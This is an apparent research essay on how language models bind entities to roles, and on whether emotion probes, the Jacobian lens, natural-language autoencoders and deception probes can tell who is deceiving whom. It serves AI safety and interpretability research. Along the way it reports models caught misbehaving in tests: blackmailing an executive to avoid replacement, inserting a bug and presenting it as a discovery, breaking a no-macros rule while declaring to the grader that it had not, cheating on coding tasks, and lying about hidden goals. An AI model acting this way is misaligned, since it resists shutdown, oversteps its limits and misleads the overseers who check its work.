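Four experiments on Qwen3-32B tested whether the model uses the prior-entity slot. They used shorter lists, with entries such as "Alice is tall. Bob is cool. Carol is funny. David is brave."

In the first, Bogdan and Lindsey asked the model who came after Alice. They also ran it on a second list in which Alice and Carol had swapped places, so that Alice came just before David. They then copied the activations at Bob's and David's sentences, which have the same words in both lists, into the original run. This shifted the model's preference from "Bob" towards "David". Copying only the attention keys, which determine where attention goes, had a larger effect than copying only the values, which determine what it retrieves. The model therefore seems to find the answer by attending to a token marked "the previous character is Alice".

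The second experiment asked whether any neighbouring characters had opposite traits. None did, but the researchers tried to make the model detect a conflict between Alice and Bob by changing the activation at "cool". For each trait x, they computed v(x), the average activation at a trait word when the previous character had trait x. They then added

Δ = 0.1 × [v(uncool) − v(tall)]

This should make the activation represent the previous character as uncool instead of tall. Adding Δ to the input of the model's MLPs, the components that process each token separately, made "yes" more likely, and subtracting it made "yes" less likely. Changing the keys and values had no such effect, so the MLPs at Bob's token appear to compare his trait with Alice's. Patching would not have shown this, because activations from a text with a real conflict could already contain the result of the comparison.

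In the third experiment, the researchers asked the model whether the list included anyone tall. Alice was funny in the original list and tall in the second. Copying the activations at Alice's sentence from the second list made the model more likely to answer "yes", but copying those at Bob's had almost no effect. In the fourth experiment, the researchers swapped Alice's and Carol's traits in the second list and asked for the name of the tall character. Again, copying the activations at Alice's and Carol's sentences changed the answer, but copying those at the following characters' sentences did not. This agrees with Tang and colleagues' finding that models gather the relevant facts when they reach a question.

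The prior-entity slot thus contains information that the model uses for some questions and not for others. The evidence is stronger for the third experiment than for the fourth. In the fourth, the model has to name the tall character, and it may rely more on Alice's own tokens, which still give her original trait. Removing that information would show whether the model can use Bob's tokens instead. In the third, one tall character anywhere is enough for a "yes", but the model still did not use the signal at Bob's tokens. Both results assume that the short lists produce the same prior-entity slot as the four-sentence descriptions on which Bogdan and Lindsey trained their probe.

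### Two subjects and one object

In those lists, every character has a sentence of their own, so the model can answer without using the prior-entity slot. Bogdan and Lindsey also wrote sentences that seem to require two bindings at one token:

"Alice prepares and Bob consumes food. Bob prepares and Alice consumes drinks."

The model then had to complete a sentence such as "Alice is the one who prepares", where the answer is "food". To store both facts at "food", the model must represent who prepares the food and who consumes it. There were 100 such texts, each with four questions, and the model had to answer immediately, without written reasoning.

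Guessing would be right half the time. A score of 75 percent isn't evidence of success either, because a model that stored only who consumes each thing could reach it by getting both questions about consuming right and guessing on the two about preparing.

Qwen3-32B scored barely above chance. Much larger models, including Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama-3.3-70B, also made frequent mistakes. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro succeeded most consistently. Nobody seems to have published results on this test for later models, but they can probably succeed too, because the more capable model did better in every family that Bogdan and Lindsey tested.

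Two control conditions used the same facts, and accuracy in both was much higher than for the original sentences. In one, each fact had its own sentence, as in "Alice prepares food. Bob consumes food.", and most models were nearly perfect. In the other, the object came first, as in "Food is prepared by Alice and consumed by Bob.", so the model can store "prepares food" at "Alice" and "consumes food" at "Bob".

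Bogdan and Lindsey conclude that the difficulty comes from having to bind two people at one token. The unusual grammar could also explain some of it. In "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food", a model may treat "Alice prepares" as a complete clause and not connect it to "food". The control with the object first doesn't rule this out, because its grammar is more common. A better control would keep the unusual construction but give the model another token where it could store the second fact.

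It is also unclear how the successful models do it. They might store a combined code for "Alice prepares" alongside one for "Bob consumes", or put each person and their verb in a separate set of directions. Or they might avoid the problem by storing one fact at "food" and the other at the full stop. Only researchers with access to the activations of Claude or Gemini could determine which of these they do. The limit may matter less for models that write out their reasoning, since they can restate the sentence as two simple ones.

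### The user, the assistant and the order of speaking

The user and the assistant are obvious candidates for permanent labels in a conversation, so Bogdan and Lindsey had the two take turns describing characters and trained the probe again. The current-entity and prior-entity slots reappeared, but no classifier consistently represented the user or the assistant. In Qwen3-32B, another classifier specialised in earlier characters described by the current speaker, so it read the assistant's characters during the assistant's turns and the user's characters during the user's turns.

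The results were the same when the user and the assistant each described themselves instead of a character, so the model did not seem to store information about "me" in a special way. But Qwen3-32B did not write the assistant's self-description. The researchers took it from the same pool as the other descriptions, which Claude Sonnet 4.5 had prepared, and only changed it to the first person, as in "I wake at dawn without alarms". The test therefore shows how the model represents a first-person description, but may not show how it represents itself.

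Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, found a similar arrangement for emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions, without naming the emotion. For each emotion, they averaged the activations over its stories and subtracted the average over all emotions. This gives each emotion, such as "afraid" or "desperate", a vector that can serve as a probe.

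These vectors influence behaviour. In one test, the model plays an email assistant that is about to be replaced and learns that the executive in charge is having an affair. An early version of the model blackmailed him 22 percent of the time, and adding a small amount of the "desperate" vector raised this to 72 percent. But the vector isn't specific to the assistant. According to Anthropic's research summary, *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), it was first active while the model read the executive's desperate emails, and later when the model decided on blackmail. Whose emotion a probe detects matters a great deal when Anthropic uses emotion probes to assess a model's welfare, as it has with another model, Claude Mythos Preview.

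To separate the speakers, Sofroniew and colleagues generated dialogues between a human and an AI assistant and chose each one's emotion at random. This matters because in ordinary conversations the two emotions are related, so a probe for the user's fear could really be detecting the assistant's concern. They then computed vectors for each speaker's emotion, separately from each speaker's turns. The four kinds of vector fell into two groups:

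| | Human's turn | Assistant's turn |
|---|---|---|
| **Human's emotion** | Present speaker | Other speaker |
| **Assistant's emotion** | Other speaker | Present speaker |

The vector for a frightened human during the human's turn was very similar to the one for a frightened assistant during the assistant's turn. The two vectors for the other speaker's fear were also very similar, but they were nearly orthogonal to the present-speaker vectors. Replacing "Human" and "Assistant" with ordinary names gave much the same vectors, so the directions depend on who is speaking, not on who is the user or the assistant. Sofroniew and colleagues can't rule out that the model also has assistant-specific representations that their method missed.

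In a dialogue between two people, the other speaker is also the previous one. The other-speaker directions could therefore be a case of the prior-entity slot, or the model might track conversation partners separately. A conversation between three people would help to distinguish these two possibilities, since the previous speaker and the person being addressed could differ. The emotions had much the same pattern of similarities in both sets of directions, whereas the traits did not. This difference may come from the methods, since the emotion study compared average activations and the trait study compared classifier weights.

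The other-speaker vectors also seem to contain some of the present speaker's reaction to the other speaker's emotion. When the researchers added the present-speaker vector for "afraid" to Claude's activations after the greeting "Hi, Claude", Claude replied that it didn't know what to do and needed help. With the other-speaker vector for "afraid", it replied, "You're safe." Adding the other-speaker vector for "angry" produced an apology. The present-speaker vectors closest to that vector were "sorry" and "guilty", though the similarities were modest (0.36 and 0.34) and could partly reflect how the model that wrote the dialogues tends to portray people's reactions. For some other emotions, the replies made little sense.

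### Who is afraid?

Suppose a probe for the current speaker's fear gives 1 on a frightened speaker's turns and 0 on a calm speaker's. If only the user is frightened, it gives 1 on the user's turns and 0 on the assistant's. If only the assistant is frightened, the values are reversed. Averaging over the whole conversation gives 0.5 in both cases if the turns are equally long, so the average doesn't show which speaker the fear is bound to.

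She must therefore keep track of whose turn each token belongs to, especially at the boundary between turns. The emotion probes predicted the emotions in the assistant's coming reply much better at the colon after "Assistant", just before the reply begins, than at the end of the user's message (correlations of 0.87 and 0.59). A reading at the colon is thus better evidence about the assistant's reply than about the user.

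When one person talks about another, knowing who is speaking isn't enough to tell whose emotion a probe reflects. Sofroniew and colleagues wrote 16 texts that give two people different emotions and then mention both people again in a later sentence. When a word such as "her" referred back to the calm person, the "calm" probe's reading was low in early layers and rose in later ones, while the reading for the other person's emotion stayed low. The model seems to retrieve a person's emotion when the text returns to them. If Alice writes that Bob is terrified and then mentions "him", a high "afraid" reading at that word is most likely about Bob, although Alice is the speaker. The original vectors come from stories about such characters, and they resemble the present-speaker vectors more than the other-speaker ones.

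Sometimes nobody in the text feels the emotion that a probe picks up. In one prompt, a user feels great after taking Tylenol for pain and asks for help getting more. When the dose was 8,000 milligrams instead of 1,000, the "terrified" probe's activation was higher in late layers, even during the user's message. The user isn't terrified, so the probe must reflect how dangerous the situation is.

A low reading doesn't show that nobody is afraid either. Sofroniew and colleagues looked for a probe that would detect a speaker's emotion at every token, including when the speaker hid it or talked about something else. On their generated dialogues, the probe identified the right emotion out of 15 between 39 and 83 percent of the time, depending on the kind of dialogue. On ordinary documents, though, the passages that activated it most had little emotional content, so it had probably learned quirks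 of the training dialogues. They also found separate vectors for emotions that a situation implies but the speaker denies. These were barely similar to the ordinary emotion vectors, so an "afraid" probe could miss a frightened person who insists that everything is fine.

Reading a single token is risky even when the text is clear. In *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, Hollowell (2026) extracted the same 171 emotion vectors from Gemma-2-27b. At least 52 percent of them were most active on tokens that don't express a concept. When a document contained a vector's own emotion word, the vector peaked on that word only 6.1 percent of the time. The person mentioned at the peak may therefore not be the person with the emotion.

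Both Hollowell and *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026), which studied two smaller open models, reproduced much of the arrangement of emotions found in Claude, including an axis from unpleasant to pleasant. This supports the idea that models represent emotion concepts, but it isn't evidence about whose emotions they represent. Hollowell found much of the same arrangement in the model's token embeddings, the vectors that words have before the model uses any context.

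Steering with the other-speaker vectors changed how Claude replied, but Sofroniew and colleagues did not test whether the model uses them to answer a question such as "Who is afraid?" Qwen3-32B used information about Alice at Bob's tokens to detect a conflict between them, but not to answer questions about Alice alone. If Claude works the same way, erasing the representation of "the other speaker is afraid" from the assistant's turn would make its reply less reassuring, but Claude would still correctly answer that the user was afraid, because it could retrieve this from the user's message.

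## Who deceives whom: roles in the J-space

When a model intends to deceive its user, its activations may represent the same concepts as when it suspects that the user intends to deceive it. A monitor that only detects which concepts are present would then give the same result in both cases. To tell them apart, it has to recover which entity is the deceiver. The symmetric score in propositional probes can't show this.

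The question became more pressing in July 2026, when *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew et al., 2026) presented a low-compute way to list the concepts that a model represents internally but leaves out of its output.

### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens turns an activation into a list of words it makes the model more likely to say, immediately or later. A small change to the residual stream at layer ℓ and token t changes the final layer's activations at that token and all later ones. The Jacobian is the matrix that describes this effect. Its entry in row i and column j is the rate at which number i in the final layer changes when number j in layer ℓ changes.

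In any single text, this matrix also depends on what the model happens to be doing there. Gurnee and colleagues want the general disposition to say a word, so they average the matrix over token positions and a thousand texts:

J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t], with t′ ≥ t

To read an activation h, they multiply it by J_ℓ and treat the result as if it came from the final layer. The model's unembedding matrix W_U, which normally converts the final activation into a score for each token in the vocabulary, then gives

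lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h))

The highest-scoring tokens form the list. Each token has its own row of W_U J_ℓ, which is a direction in the residual stream called the token's J-lens vector.

There are more J-lens vectors than dimensions, so weighted sums of them could produce almost any activation. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the J-space as the set of points made by adding only a few J-lens vectors, usually at most 25, with no negative weights. An activation's J-space component is the nearest such point, and it typically accounts for less than a tenth of the variance.

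This small component strongly influences what the model reports. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to think of a sport, "Soccer" appeared on the list before the model named it, and swapping the "Soccer" vector for the "Rugby" vector made it answer "Rugby". In a larger test, the researchers split the model's representation of each concept into its J-space component and the rest. Swapping the J-space component brought the new concept into the model's top five answers in 59 percent of trials, compared with 5 percent when they swapped the rest.

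### The word "fake" in three audits

The lens often found relevant thoughts in safety tests. In the email assistant's blackmail test, its lists included "leverage", "threat" and "survival" before Sonnet 4.5 wrote anything, but also "fake" and "fictional". When the researchers removed the directions for words like "fake" and "fictional", the share of runs in which the model said the scenario was a test fell from 71 percent to 3 percent, and the number in which it attempted blackmail rose from 0 to 13 out of 180.

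The lens also worked on two models that researchers had trained to misbehave. One had learned to cheat on coding tasks, and its lists contained "secretly", "fraud" and "trick" even when it began an ordinary programming task. The other had learned to exploit the biases of the models that scored it in training. Its lists contained "reward" and "bias" even for prompts as ordinary as a multiplication problem, while a comparison model's lists never did.

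In three of the audits, the word "fake" had three different bindings. In the blackmail test, it described the scenario. It also appeared when Claude Opus 4.5 read invented search results, where someone else was trying to deceive the model. In the third case, Claude Opus 4.6 was the deceiver. It had failed to find a bug and decided to insert one and present it as a discovery. The researchers had read the transcripts, and could not have told these cases apart from the word lists alone.

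The token at which a word appears is some evidence of whom the word concerns. In the model that cheated on coding tasks, deception words were most frequent at an "I" that began its reply, which Gurnee and colleagues tentatively connect with the model's identity. But we can't always attribute the words on a speaker's tokens to that speaker. In the Tylenol example, "unsafe" and "dangerous" appeared during the user's message about the overdose, but they were the assistant's assessments. If "fraud" appears during a user's message, it may reflect the model's suspicion of the user or its own plan to commit fraud.

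Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that a list with "spider", "legs" and "eight" shows that those concepts are present, but not how the model binds them together. Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues add in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that several words on a list may describe aspects of a single object or scene.

The J-space could encode roles even though it is built by addition. If the deceiver always had the larger weight, "the model deceives the user" would be 2·model + 1·user + 1·deceive, "the user deceives the model" would be 1·model + 2·user + 1·deceive, and a linear probe could easily distinguish them. Only an experiment can show whether models do anything like this.

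### Testing for roles

Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues ran such an experiment in *A Bag of Concepts?*. They wrote groups of four sentences in which the same two people swap roles and positions. After each sentence, they asked the model who had acted and compared the probabilities of the two possible answers. The table shows one group. The last column is the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of "doctor" to that of "lawyer", so a positive number means "doctor" is the more probable answer.

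| Sentence | Doctor's role | Log-odds for "doctor" |
|---|---|---|
| The doctor treated the lawyer. | Acts | +8.75 |
| The lawyer was treated by the doctor. | Acts | +8.37 |
| The doctor was treated by the lawyer. | Acted on | −1.00 |
| The lawyer treated the doctor. | Acted on | −2.38 |

The doctor comes first in one sentence of each kind, so the role can't be determined from word order alone. The main set had 2,400 sentences about three pairs (doctor and nurse, teacher and student, driver and passenger) in four grammatical constructions. The models were Qwen3.6-27B, Gemma-3-12B and Gemma-3-27B-IT. Only Gemma-3-27B-IT had been trained to follow instructions.

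Dawlah and colleagues first tested whether a linear probe could decode the role. They took the activation at the end of the sentence, about three quarters of the way through the layers, and split it into a J-space component of at most 16 words and the remainder. For comparison, they projected the activation onto 16 random dimensions. Guessing would be right half the time.

| Probe reads | Qwen3.6-27B | Gemma-3-12B | Gemma-3-27B-IT |
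|---|---|---|---|
| Full residual stream | 98.9% | 97.5% | 97.8% |
| Everything outside the J-space | 98.4% | 94.9% | 97.4% |
| Random subspace | 64.3% | 58.9% | 59.0% |
| J-space | 58.7% | 57.3% | 57.4% |

The J-space therefore contains little of the information about roles that a probe can find elsewhere in the same activation, though it contains some, since its scores are above 50 percent. Probes that multiply parts of the activation together didn't do better on the J-space than on the random subspace either. The comparison with the random subspace is inexact because the 16 random dimensions are the same for every sentence, while the 16 words that define the J-space change from sentence to sentence, which may make a consistent pattern harder for a probe to find.

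### Below chance on new pairs

The near-perfect scores did not carry over to new people. When Dawlah and colleagues trained the probe on two pairs of people and tested it on the third, accuracy at the same token fell to 28.3 percent for the full residual stream and 32.0 percent for the J-space. A score this far below chance doesn't mean that the activation lacks information, because reversing every answer would make the full-stream probe right about 72 percent of the time. Whatever the probe used to distinguish the roles in the training pairs usually gave the wrong answer for the third pair.

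A tensor product could behave like this. Let d and n be the vectors for doctor and nurse, and let a and p be the roles of acting and being acted on. If the doctor acts, the code is d ⊗ a + n ⊗ p. If the nurse acts, it is d ⊗ p + n ⊗ a. The difference between them is

(d − n) ⊗ (a − p)

For a driver and a passenger, with vectors r and s, the difference is (r − s) ⊗ (a − p). A probe that has learned the first difference will classify the new pair correctly if d − n and r − s point in broadly the same direction, but will reverse the roles if they point in opposite directions. The probe could therefore fail even if the roles were perfectly regular, because nothing in it specifies which of the new people to track. To avoid this, a probe would need the person's name as an input, as in Smolensky's unbinding.

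That is only one possible explanation. Dawlah and colleagues attribute the reversal to the probing setup. The J-space score was 32.0 percent on all three models, which supports their explanation. Either way, the 98 percent score shows only that a probe can read the roles of familiar people, not that it has found a general direction for "the one who acts".

At the person's own token, it is clear whose role the probe should predict, and some information did transfer to new pairs. The full residual stream scored 59 to 64 percent, and the J-space scored 51 to 52 percent. On Qwen, the 16 random dimensions scored 71 percent, well above the full stream's 59. Since a projection can't contain more information than the whole activation, the full-stream probe must have relied partly on details of the training words.

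### Steering and ablation

The second test was whether changing the activation changes the binding. For each person, Dawlah and colleagues estimated the direction that most increases the model's tendency to name that person as the one who acted. In the example above, the average log-odds for "doctor" are 8.56 when the doctor acts and −1.69 when the doctor is acted on, a gap of 10.25. This gap should shrink if pushing the activation along the "doctor" direction changes which person the model represents as the one who acted. If the push only makes "doctor" a more likely answer overall, both averages shift together and the gap stays the same.

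In the two Gemma models, the push changed the answers, but it changed the gap no more than a push towards someone who wasn't in the sentence did. In Qwen, the push didn't even change the answers in the intended way.

This result is weak evidence that the J-space plays no part in binding. To check the strength of their edits, Dawlah and colleagues swapped the J-lens components of two words, such as "doctor" and "nurse". This should have raised the probability of the other word by at least 0.05, but the largest increase in any model was 0.0048. They edited only one layer and one token, whereas Gurnee and colleagues changed every token in their test with sports. It also isn't clear that the steering test concerns the J-space in particular, because the formula for the direction uses the whole residual stream.

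In the third test, they removed the ten most active J-lens directions and measured how much this damaged the model's answers about roles. They then subtracted the damage to a control question about which person matched a professional description, and called the difference the binding-specific deficit.

| Model | Token | Role accuracy before | Role accuracy after | Deficit, J-space | Deficit, random directions |
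|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | Person | 79.0% | 76.8% | 0.014 | −0.009 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Person | 88.3% | 73.6% | 0.273 | 0.101 |
| Gemma-3-27B-IT | Person | 99.0% | 74.0% | 0.275 | 0.006 |
| Gemma-3-27B-IT | End of sentence | 99.0% | 99.1% | −0.001 | 0.000 |

In Gemma-3-27B-IT, removing the J-space at the person's token clearly damaged binding, and the effect also appeared with two other versions of the lens. Dawlah and colleagues count this as one positive result out of three and suggest that the model's size or its instruction training could explain it. But Gemma-3-12B, which is smaller and has no instruction training, had almost the same deficit. They exclude that result because the role and control questions failed their test for equal difficulty. The exclusion is reasonable, but it leaves the result unclear rather than negative. Only the Qwen result is good evidence that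 a model can bind people to roles without the J-space at their tokens.

The damage in Gemma-3-27B-IT may be consistent with the decoding test, because a binding needs both a role and a filler, the entity that has that role. The J-space at "doctor" could supply the person's identity while other directions supply the role. Removing either would prevent the model from answering who treated whom. The control question should detect a loss of identity, unless the model can answer it from other tokens.

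These complications affect the decoding result least. In all three models, information about roles is much easier to read outside the J-space, so we shouldn't expect a list of J-lens words to show who deceives whom. The evidence doesn't support the broader claim that models don't use the J-space for binding, since one model showed the opposite and the edits may have been too weak in the others. Dawlah and colleagues also tested only sentences that state who did what to whom, and a model may represent its own plans differently. The failure on new pairs may matter less for a monitor than it seems, because the two entities are usually the same. A probe trained specifically on "model" and "user" could work even without a general direction for the deceiver.

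### Descriptions in sentences

A sentence can state roles that a list of words leaves open. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained language models to describe activations in ordinary prose. One copy of the model, the verbaliser V, receives an activation h and writes a description. A second, shortened copy, the reconstructor R, reads only the description and tries to recover the activation. Training minimises the squared error

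‖h − R(V(h))‖²

Nobody has to label what the activations mean. The researchers first train both parts of the autoencoder on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of text, because without this step the verbaliser produces nonsense. They then use reinforcement learning to reward descriptions that lead to accurate reconstructions. The autoencoders recover 60 to 80 percent of the variance in the activations.

Their descriptions can distinguish a model that is deceiving from one that is being deceived. When Claude Opus 4.6 took a version of the blackmail test, one description read "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". Claude Mythos Preview had to write a script without macros, but it used one anyway and added a variable declaring that it had not. The descriptions presented the variable as the model's way to mislead whoever graded the work. A list containing "trick" and "grader"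 would not show who was deceiving whom.

The descriptions often contain false details. For a text about Korean historical records, the verbaliser's description included a specific source that the text didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about the general theme were more accurate than claims about specifics, and that true claims were more likely to recur at neighbouring tokens. They therefore recommend reading descriptions for their themes. But who deceives whom is a specific detail, so a description could be right that a conversation between a model and a user involves deception and still reverse the roles.

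The training objective penalises swapped roles only if they make the reconstruction worse. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that a description can contain enough information to identify an activation and still be wrong about what the activation does. Suppose the verbaliser always wrote "the user deceives the model" for activations in which the model deceives the user. The reconstructor could learn to turn this sentence into the right activation, and the error would be low. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked for hidden codes by paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French, which made reconstruction only slightly worse. But a paraphrase or translation would preserve the swapped roles, so this check can't detect the problem.

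Another objection is that the verbaliser may guess the text around the activation instead of reading what the model thinks. If the text says that Alice deceived Bob, the verbaliser could repeat that. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) provides some evidence against this objection. It applied verbalisers to models that had learned to hint at a secret word but never say it, and the descriptions named the word at 14 to 27 percent of tokens. The verbalisers had not been trained on these models. Still, a secret word is a single concept, and the hints might have helped the verbaliser guess it.

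An activation oracle is a related tool that answers questions about an activation, so a researcher could ask it who is deceiving whom. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) compared oracles with autoencoders by having monitors choose the true account of a model's state. Monitors did somewhat better with an autoencoder's descriptions than with an oracle's answers to a generic request. The two outputs shared only a minority of their concepts, although they described the same activations, so if both gave an entity the same role, that would be more persuasive than either output alone.

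Interventions could test the roles more directly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rewarded" to "penalised" in descriptions, reconstructed activations from the old and new versions, and added the difference to the model. This made Opus 4.6 more likely to follow the user's request instead of pursuing the reward. One could swap "model" and "user" in a description in the same way and see whether the model's behaviour changes accordingly. Nobody seems to have published this test or the comparison between autoencoders and the J-space that Dawlah and colleagues propose.

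### What deception probes learn

A deception probe is meant to detect whether one entity is deceiving another. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* defines strategic deception as a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in another entity in order to achieve some outcome. This definition involves a deceiver, a target, a false belief and a goal, but most probes output only one number.

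*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) describes a typical way to train a deception probe. The model makes the same factual statement twice, once when told to pretend to be an honest person and once when told to pretend to be a deceptive one. The probe learns to separate the two sets of activations. Since the speaker is always the model, the probe never has to learn who is deceptive. Similarly, a probe for "red square" trained only on pictures with one object never has to learn whether the red object is the square one.

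A probe trained to detect lies may instead learn to detect the instruction to lie. In a control experiment, *The Truth Was Never Gone* inserted responses that made no claim about the value in question, so none was a lie. Probes could still distinguish honest from deceptive instructions.

When a model plays a character, it is unclear whose beliefs should determine whether it is lying. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) had three models play 15 characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther and a medieval physician. They count a statement as a lie if it contradicts what the model says in its usual assistant role, even if the character believes the statement. Many of the eight probes they tested failed to track the assistant's beliefs, especially when true and false answers appeared under the same character's instructions.

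To find out why, they separated truth from three things that usually accompany it. In one test, the instructions said that a character called Nora privately believed that 7 × 6 = 13, so the true answer contradicted her belief. Another test made the false answer more likely, and in the third, only the false answer followed a formatting instruction. Every earlier probe failed at least one test, but a new probe passed all three. Its training included true answers that violated instructions, which made it less likely to confuse truth with following instructions.

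Mahadik and Skapars (2026), in *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, instead use such characters to find better directions. They had Llama 3.2-3B play deceptive characters, such as a spin doctor, and honest ones, such as a fact checker. Probes restricted to the three main directions along which these characters differed generally transferred better to new kinds of deception. But these directions describe the kind of character the model is playing and may not distinguish a spin doctor from a fact checker exposing one.

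### Deception by someone else

*Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (2026) has the closest available test of that distinction. It applied existing deception probes to a model that was reciting someone else's deceptive line as an actor, translating it or paraphrasing it. A translator who accurately renders a lie isn't deceiving anyone, but the probes often had high false positive rates on these tasks.

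This suggests that the probes respond to deceptive content whoever is responsible for it. The test isn't decisive, because the model still writes the deceptive words itself. The probes also responded to sarcasm and to deliberately wrong answers in a game, though neither involves deception. They may therefore be detecting false or suspicious wording, rather than deception attributed to the wrong person.

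A question put to the model can specify whose deception a probe should detect. Cooney trained a probe to read the model's activation as the model answers a question such as "did you lie in the last message?". *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) develops this approach with 163,016 labelled transcripts. In many of them, the model first answers a question honestly or dishonestly and then says whether it answered truthfully. All four combinations occur, and the label depends only on the final reply, so a transcript in which the model lies and then admits it counts as honest. A probe that detects a lie anywhere in the conversation would fail on these examples, so it must learn to connect dishonesty with a particular statement.

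Their strongest probe is a small transformer that reads several layers and tokens at once. In one test, two models with different hidden goals both deny having the same goal. The denial is a lie for one model and true for the other, and the researchers removed the written reasoning that could have revealed which model was lying. The probe scored the lie higher than the honest denial in 99.5 percent of comparisons. With a threshold set in advance, it caught 94 percent of the lies and wrongly flagged 3 percent of the honest denials. Since the two conversations look the same, the probe must be using information about the model that isn't in the text. Cooney had found probes ineffective on models with hidden goals, so better training data and a more flexible probe evidently help.

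These probes detect only statements that the model believes are false, so they miss other kinds of concealment. Anthropic makes the same point about lie detectors in general. In the test with hidden goals, only the model could be lying, so the result doesn't show what the probe would do if the user were lying.

To test whether a probe for the model's dishonesty distinguishes the model's lies from the user's, one could write conversations in which only the model lies, only the user lies, both lie or neither does, keeping the wording as similar as possible. The probe should respond only when the model lies, regardless of whether the user does. Some conversations should include a user's lie that the model has detected, because that is when its activations are most likely to represent deception by someone else. One could then change the follow-up question from "Did you respond truthfully?" to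 "Did the user respond truthfully?" and see whether the probe's score now depends on whether the user lied.
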